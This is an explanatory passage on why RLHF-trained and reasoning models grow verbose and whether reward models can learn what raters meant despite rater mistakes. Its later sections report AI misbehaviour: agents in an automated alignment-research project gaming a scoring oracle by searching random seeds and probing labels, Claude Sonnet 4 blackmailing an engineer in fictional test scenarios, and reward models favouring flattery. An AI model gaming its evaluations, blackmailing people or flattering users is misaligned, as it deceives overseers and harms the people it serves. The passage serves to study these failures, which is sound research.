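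They also tested SamPO, a variant of DPO that compares equal numbers of tokens from the two answers. If the sum over tokens were the main cause of the extra length, SamPO should have shortened the answers. But the small model's answers averaged 421 tokens, longer than under ordinary DPO, and the larger model's answers hardly changed in length.

Averaging over tokens also has a drawback. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports that averaging significantly lowered scores on two chatbot benchmarks, and explains that it acts like a weaker drift penalty. *Limite 1B* applies a β of 5 to the average, which is equivalent to applying 0.05 to the sum for a 100-token answer but only 0.01 for a 500-token one.

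Ferrara and colleagues' own method gives each annotator an extra parameter for a taste for length, so that the policy doesn't have to fit that taste itself. This removed about half of DPO's lengthening. The policy's implicit reward also predicted labels almost equally well whether or not the two answers differed much in length. The remaining lengthening, about 50 tokens, is a rough upper estimate of how much came from other sources, such as real differences in quality or the algorithm. The true figure may be lower because the parameter covered only pairs in which one answer was at least 1.5 times as long as the other, and raters may also have favoured the longer answer when the difference was smaller.

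### Longer answers without any raters

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and developers often train them on problems that a program can check, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The text still tends to get longer as training goes on, even though this reward involves no rater preferences and no reward model that could amplify them.

The most obvious reason is that a model solves more problems when it tries a second method or checks its arithmetic, so training reinforces the extra steps. A program that checks answers also stays reliable when the policy changes, so developers often drop the drift penalty for this kind of training, which leaves nothing to hold length down.

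The algorithm can add to this. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the policy writes several answers to each problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. But GRPO divides each answer's total push by the number of tokens in it:

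push on each token ∝ advantage / length of the answer

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, every token in a 100-token answer gets a push of −0.01, while every token in a 1,000-token answer gets only −0.001, so longer wrong answers get less discouragement per token. Among correct answers, the shorter ones get more encouragement per token.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and removed both divisions to produce a corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO. When they trained a small model on maths problems, answers got longer as rewards rose under both algorithms, which suggests some of the growth was useful. Under GRPO, answers kept growing after rewards began to level off. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this and made wrong answers much shorter.

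They found the same division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula doesn't contain it. One of the five was TRL, the library that Singhal and colleagues used, though perhaps in a different version. It's hard to say whether the flaw would have made their chatbots' answers longer or shorter. If a reward model favours length, long answers usually have a positive advantage, and among answers with a positive advantage, the division favours shorter ones.

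The direction also depends on how often the model succeeds. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) points out that hard problems produce more wrong attempts, so GRPO pushes the model towards longer answers until it can solve most of the problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that a small model's wrong answers tended to be longer than its correct ones during GRPO training. That fits the argument, but the wrong answers may be longer simply because harder problems take more words to attempt.

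Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, doubt that the bias matters much in GRPO, because correct and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that adjusts whole answers instead of separate tokens. When they changed only the loss, GRPO lengthened a model's answers and GSPO shortened them. GSPO discards updates that are too large, and in practice it discards more from wrong answers than from correct ones. Correct answers then have more influence on training, and the division by length favours the short ones.

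When Liu, Yin and colleagues cancelled the division in GSPO, answers became about one and a half times as long, and the larger of two text models improved from 76.7% to 83.6% accuracy on a set of competition problems. Removing the same term from another algorithm had shortened its wrong answers. Adding harder maths to the training set was also enough to make GSPO's answers grow rather than shrink.

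These results are about the length of a model's reasoning, not the length of the reply a user reads. They don't show that a model trained to check its algebra at length will also add unrequested facts, such as Jupiter's diameter, to a one-word answer. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of research on AI-written code, lists reward models' length bias and GRPO's loss as two plausible causes of verbosity, but it found no direct measurement of whether wordy reasoning leads to wordy code.

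### What happens when developers penalise length

Developers can counteract lengthening from any source by penalizing the policy for each token, but the penalty can easily be too strong. Ferrara and colleagues tested the penalty that Park and colleagues had proposed for DPO. A mild version removed 77% of the added length in the small model and 89% in the larger one, but it also overcorrected, and the policies favored the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length. At the strength Park and colleagues had published, the small model's answers fell to an average of 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's average, and the share of answers with formatting rose to 70%.

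Formatting had barely changed under ordinary DPO, so the penalty seems to have redirected the optimization pressure toward formatting. Lamparth and colleagues similarly found that a length penalty made a chatbot more confident and less accurate.

Penalties can also change how a reasoning model works. After training with a penalty on long correct solutions to maths problems, the small model Qwen3-4B correctly counted the one spelling mistake in a long text 84% of the time, down from 94%. In half of its failures, it had checked the text paragraph by paragraph instead of word by word. The training also had a good side effect, as the model's written reasoning more often acknowledged relying on a planted hint when the hint had changed its answer to a multiple-choice question.

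### What a chatbot's length cannot settle

In the bell-curve example, the average length depends on g / β, so an observer can't infer g, the reward model's length weight, from a long answer alone. Suppose the raters' length preference, b, is 0.1 per standard deviation. With β at 0.04, training on a faithful reward model (g = 0.1) lengthens answers by 2.5 standard deviations. Training on a reward model that triples the raters' preference (g = 0.3) lengthens them by the same amount if β is 0.12.

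For this reason, a policy whose answers are twice as long as its raters' favourites may have fit the ratings faithfully, or it may have failed to attach the reward to the concept of a good answer. The same is true of a policy whose answers keep getting longer as training continues or as the drift penalty weakens. Both explanations also remain possible when most of the reward gain came from length, because length may just be easier to change than anything else the reward model scores highly. And if a reasoning model rambles, there may be no preference labels that could explain it and no rater whose approval the model could be seeking.

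To separate these causes, an experiment would have to hold the algorithm fixed. Researchers could train one reward model on the original labels and another on corrected ones, adjust both to give their scores the same spread, and run identical policy training with each. Any difference in length between the two policies' answers would then come from the labels and how the reward models fitted them. If answers still grew longer under a reward model whose measured length weight was zero, the cause would be the policy's training or longer answers being better.

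## Can a network learn what raters meant from labels that contain their mistakes?

Comparing a policy trained on the original labels with one trained on corrected labels requires somebody to correct the labels. It would take far less work if a network could infer from ordinary preference labels what raters were trying to reward, without also learning their mistakes. People often make this kind of inference. If a teacher gives top marks to long essays, most students will guess that the teacher wants good essays and is a little too impressed by length.

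The network would have to learn b\*, the weight raters would endorse giving length on reflection, from labels shaped by b, the weight they actually give it. With plenty of labels, a better inductive bias can't make a standard reward model do this, because a reward based on b\* fits the labels worse than one based on b.

The network needs a separate parameter for the raters' mistakes. Engineers could give it two length weights, v for what ten extra words are worth and e for how much raters overrate them. The network would use both during training to predict what raters choose. The engineers would drop e before using the scores to train a policy.

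### One set of choices, many explanations

In the Jupiter example, where 60% of raters choose the padded answer, v and e must add up to b, which is 0.1. The labels don't determine anything else about them.

| Explanation of the raters' choices | v | e | Predicted share choosing the padded answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want the extra words | 0.10 | 0 | 60% |
| They don't care about the extra words but are impressed by length | 0 | 0.10 | 60% |
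| They would slightly prefer to be spared the words but are impressed by length | −0.05 | 0.15 | 60% |
| They dislike the words and tend to choose against their own wishes | −0.10 | 0.20 | 60% |

More labels would make the estimate of 60% more precise, but they wouldn't favour any row. Ordinary training would produce an arbitrary compromise. The loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so with equal learning rates each label changes both by the same amount, and if they start at zero they both end at 0.05. If e's learning rate is three times v's, v ends at 0.025. No choice of learning rates can make v reach −0.05, because training pushes both weights upwards.

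In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that the problem is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents their wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function entirely. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, since the result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, an AI acting on the person's behalf can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst one possible.

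The usual response to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as simple as any. For example, a person might want exactly what they do and never err, want nothing and act out of fixed habit, or want the opposite of everything they do and always choose the worst way to get it. A short program can construct each of these explanations from the behaviour alone. A believable explanation has to include much more, such as why an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

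They argue for that last step informally but don't prove it. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, and a neural network's inductive bias isn't the same as program length. Still, the table shows the problem for length bias. The first row needs one number and the third needs two, so a learner that prefers simplicity would favour the explanation that raters are right about length and fit their labels, mistakes included.

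### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong, which the observer can't derive from behaviour. Existing remedies for length bias already rely on such assumptions. Huang and colleagues' correction assumes that longer answers are no better on average. Shen and colleagues' method, in which they quickly trained a small network and then discarded it, assumes that whatever a network learns fastest is error. Either assumption would determine the value of v, but either could be wrong.

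It seems more reasonable to assume that raters judge well when they can check an answer. In the earlier invented example, raters who knew the answer chose the padded version 45% of the time, compared with 75% for raters who didn't. If the first group made no systematic error, v is −0.05. If extra words are worth the same to both groups, the second group's weight of about 0.27 must include an error of about 0.32. But an explanation may be more useful to someone who doesn't know the answer, so part of that 0.32 may be a legitimate preference.

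New data can also help, such as raters' revised choices after they learn which parts of an answer were false or added nothing. A revised choice is still only behaviour, so treating it as a better guide to the rater's values is another assumption, though one few people would dispute. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people must share assumptions of this kind, because they often agree about who is being irrational. They also cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures, and that people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Even a careful estimate of b\* may therefore depend somewhat on how researchers question raters.

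Pretraining might supply the shared assumptions. A language model learns from text in which people complain about waffle, admit to skimming, and explain each other's mistakes, so it might be able to predict which choices a rater would regret. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour without such assumptions. But training on the ratings doesn't require the network to base its reward on that prediction, and Wentworth argues that training favours matching the ratings wherever they differ from the real aim.

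### Random mistakes and shared ones

Neural networks can learn well from labels that contain many random mistakes. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled images for each correctly labelled one. Only about 11 in every 101 labels were right, compared with the 10 expected by chance. Their best network still recognised 91% of new digits. The random mistakes were spread over all the wrong digits and largely cancelled out, which left a small surplus of correct labels to learn from. The networks needed more correctly labelled images as the noise increased. Reaching 90% accuracy took 2,000 of them when there were ten random labels for each clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

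Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a version of this. If mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy in the limit of unlimited data, as long as the share of mislabelled examples is below

(K − 1) / K

where K is the number of options. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the experiment with 100 random labels about 89% of labels were wrong.

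A preference label has two options, so random mistakes don't change which answer the majority prefers as long as they reverse fewer than 50% of labels. Suppose that on reflection 45% of people would choose a padded answer about Jupiter over a concise one, and that careless clicking reverses one label in five. The share choosing the padded answer becomes 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 55%, or 47%. A reward model trained on these labels would underestimate how much people dislike padding, but it would still score the concise answer higher. Raising the share from 45% to 60% would take a mistake that many raters share, because random reversals below the 50% limit can't push it past half.

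The digit experiments therefore don't show that biased ratings reduce a network's accuracy only slightly. Rolnick and colleagues tested mistakes that favoured particular wrong digits, and the networks still performed well as long as the correct label remained the most common one. But the chance of each wrong label depended only on which digit an image showed, not on anything else in the image. Mistakes caused by a preference for length depend on the particular answers being compared, and if 60% of raters choose padding that they would reject on reflection, the most common label is wrong. Even random mistakes may do more harm when researchers later train a policy on the learned reward, as Tien and colleagues did with simulated robots.

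### Strong models with weak teachers

A network could still do better than its labels if the mistakes in them were harder to learn than the truth. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI. They trained a small language model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on the small model's labels, including its mistakes. They called the small model the weak supervisor and the large one the strong student. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

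gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that reaches 65% accuracy when its supervisor is at 60% and the ceiling is 80% has recovered a quarter of the gap. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would score 60% and recover none of it.

Student models nearly always outperformed the weaker models that supervised them. When a model about as capable as GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models. This rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. Larger students also copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them. Pretraining can evidently bias a model towards the truth over at least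 some kinds of error.

The results for reward models were much worse. Students trained on the data behind ChatGPT's reward models usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 5 percentage points more, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. An extra round of training on the text of the answers, ignoring which ones people preferred, increased recovery by 10 to 20 points. Even with both improvements, students recovered only 30% to 40% of the gap.

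Burns and colleagues leave open why reward modelling was harder. The "correct" labels in that experiment were human preference labels, so a student that recovered the whole gap would have matched a model trained directly on the raters' choices, including any excessive preference for length. The experiment therefore tests whether a network can avoid a weaker model's errors in imitating human raters, not whether it can avoid the raters' own errors. It most resembles the case of Skywork's reward models, which learned mostly from labels produced by other AI models.

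#### Which mistakes a student copies

In further experiments, Burns and colleagues changed which labels were wrong but not how many. They first fitted simple classifiers to a language model's internal representation of science questions. The supervisor, which supplied the labels, could use only some of the features available to the student trained on them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's mistakes exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor. When the mistakes were made random instead, the student was far more accurate than its labels.

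In another test, which comes close to length bias, researchers reversed the labels of the examples with the longest prompts, so that length alone predicted where the mistakes were. Student models learned these mistakes much faster than the ordinary mistakes of a weak model. The test concerned long prompts, not long answers, and most of the tasks weren't about preferences. Still, if a reward model can detect length as easily as these students did, raters' preference for length is among the errors it is most likely to learn.

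Burns and colleagues also added the supervisor's label to each prompt, which made it trivial for the student model to copy. The average share of the performance gap recovered fell from about 20% to almost zero. They worry that something similar could happen with more capable models, which train on so much human writing that they may predict human judgements very well. The student models had no comparable training in imitating the small language models that supervised them, so the main results may be too optimistic about learning from people.

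In a more encouraging result for concept attachment, training a model on a weak supervisor's flawed labels made the correct distinction easier to find in its internal states. On a set of language tasks, a simple classifier trained on correct labels could identify the right answer from the original model's internal states 72% of the time, and 78% of the time after the model had trained on the flawed labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The model trained on flawed labels still reproduced some of the mistakes in its own outputs. If a modest number of correct labels were enough to train the classifier, developers could use a large set of cheap ratings to bring out the concept and a small set of careful ones to attach the reward to it.

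#### Later attempts

Later theoretical work supports the worry about training for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and finds that the student is limited mainly by the quality of the weak model and by overfitting to its labels.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, found that a student's lead over its supervisor can also shrink on unfamiliar data. They trained reward models on weak labels for one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same general kind. A student from the Qwen family beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on the harmlessness data it had trained on, but by only 0.52 points on another harmlessness dataset. They then added a penalty when the student's internal representation of an answer moved away from the original pretrained model's. Training with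 this penalty was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons. In one comparison, it raised the student's lead on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.60 points to 4.41, though in another the student was 2.61 points behind its supervisor.

The penalty is a deliberate inductive bias toward what the student network learned before it saw any labels. It can help the student avoid learning the quirks of one dataset. But if raters for every dataset overvalue length, the test labels contain the same mistake, and a student that kept it would score better on Le and colleagues' measure.

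In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic reported a much larger gain in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They first spent seven days tuning existing methods on chat preferences, with small open models as supervisor and student, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97%.

One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, resembles the split between v and e. It first asks the untrained student which of two answers is better, using several wordings and both orders, and treats the result as a provisional opinion. It then estimates how often the supervisor errs on different kinds of example, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student's provisional opinion is that a padded answer has a 30% chance of being better. If the supervisor picks padded answers 90% of the time when they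 are better and 60% of the time when they are worse, its vote for padding raises that chance only to 39%:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.39

A supervisor that picked a worse answer that was padded only 10% of the time would raise the figure to 79%. The method breaks the tie by assuming the student's predictions are a reasonable starting point. If the student also favored padding, the method would treat the supervisor's mistakes as correct.

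That opinion may not be informative enough in practice. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this method with Claude Sonnet 4 on a dataset about helpfulness in chat, and the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. They found that the model's initial preferences between answers were too weak to correct many labels, though they had asked for them in only one simple way. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the project, reports that the agents' best method carried over to other subjects, recovering 94% of the gap on maths and 47% on code. The second-best method recovered 75% on maths but made the results on code worse.

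The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked and get a score calculated from the correct labels each time, which nobody can do for b\*. Some exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the one that scored best, or by changing one prediction at a time to find the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but even honest searching relied on the score. A reward model can't be scored against what raters would choose on reflection unless someone has already collected those choices.

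### Removing length from a finished reward model

Fein and colleagues deleted the verbosity direction from the finished reward models, without changing the labels or the training. The table shows how often each model scored a correct maths answer above an incorrect one of ordinary length, before and after the deletion.

| Reward model | Concise correct answers, before and after | Padded correct answers, before and after |
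|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2%, 81.9% | 56.2%, 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9%, 84.5% | 71.0%, 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3%, 78.9% | 67.5%, 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2%, 75.3% | 67.7%, 69.8% |
| DeBERTa | 49.5%, 45.8% | 83.7%, 46.6% |

The first four models are the newer ones, and all of them did worse on padded answers before the change. In the AllenAI model, removing one direction closed about three-quarters of the difference between padded and concise answers. The change has a simple effect on the score:

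new score = w · h − (p · h)(w · p)

Here w · h is the original score, p · h measures how strongly the answer registers as verbose, and w · p measures how much the scoring weights reward or penalize verbosity. The deletion removes that reward or penalty and leaves the rest of the score unchanged.

Since the scoring weights stayed the same, the newer models must already have been using information about correctness while also penalizing verbosity. They seem to have had a usable concept of quality, which their scores mixed with length. DeBERTa had no such concept and fell to about chance on padded answers once the direction was removed.

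The jump from 56.2% to 75.5% is weaker evidence than it appears. Every padded answer in the test was correct, so any bonus for length would have raised the figure, even if the model could not recognise a correct answer. A fairer test would include padded wrong answers. Fein and colleagues also ran a test closer to ordinary use, in which each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to a maths question. Removing the direction nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, but raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The models could evidently judge correctness fairly well, and length seldom changed which answer they picked.

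Correctness in school maths is also much easier to define than what makes a good answer to an open question. And the deletion relied on a normative assumption, since Fein and colleagues decided in advance that a difference in length between two correct answers shouldn't matter.

The same technique failed for flattery. Removing a direction associated with agreeing with the user couldn't stop the models from endorsing users' wrong answers without also making them endorse fewer right ones or causing some other trade-off. Raters have good reason to like agreement when the user is right, and the networks apparently didn't represent that reason separately enough from flattery. Length could cause the same difficulty where extra words are sometimes useful and sometimes padding.

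*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a related repair. The researchers made changes that shouldn't affect which answer is better, such as adding a sentence to the worse answer that calls it helpful and safe. They recorded which internal features became unusually active when the reward model changed its preference. Suppressing those features restored many of the correct preferences without retraining. As with verbosity, people first had to decide which changes shouldn't matter.

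### Adding reasons to the examples

A preference label omits the rater's reason, which would distinguish the rows in the first table. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested what reasons add when Anthropic trains a model on examples of good behaviour. They used fictional situations in which Claude Sonnet 4 could pursue its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer. The model misbehaved 22% of the time.

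They first trained it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. Selecting the examples with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF worked even less well, apparently because that model evaluated such situations poorly. They then produced new responses in which the assistant also behaved well but was more likely to discuss its ethics and values. Training on the best set of these reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and a larger set reduced it to about 1%.

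They got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset that hardly resembled the test. In it, the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, so the assistant was never the one tempted to misbehave. The model trained on this advice also did best on a broader assessment of its behaviour. The examples that only showed good actions were much closer to the test, but they apparently left open too many explanations of why the assistant had acted that way.

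Much of the improvement came from better data. Claude revised each piece of advice to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how it should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%. The revisions added information about what the researchers wanted, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn the intended concept from labels that contain raters' mistakes.

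In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained the model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well before its ordinary chat training, and the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. They think that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, which includes a good deal of science fiction about dangerous AIs. Changing that background changes the model's inductive bias. The result also shows that the concepts a network brings from pretraining aren't necessarily the ones its designers want.

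To reduce length bias, developers could ask raters to explain when extra detail helped and when it got in the way, then train on those explanations along with the raters' choices. This would work less well when raters don't know they have made a mistake. A rater who takes length as a sign of accuracy may sincerely write that the padded answer was better researched.
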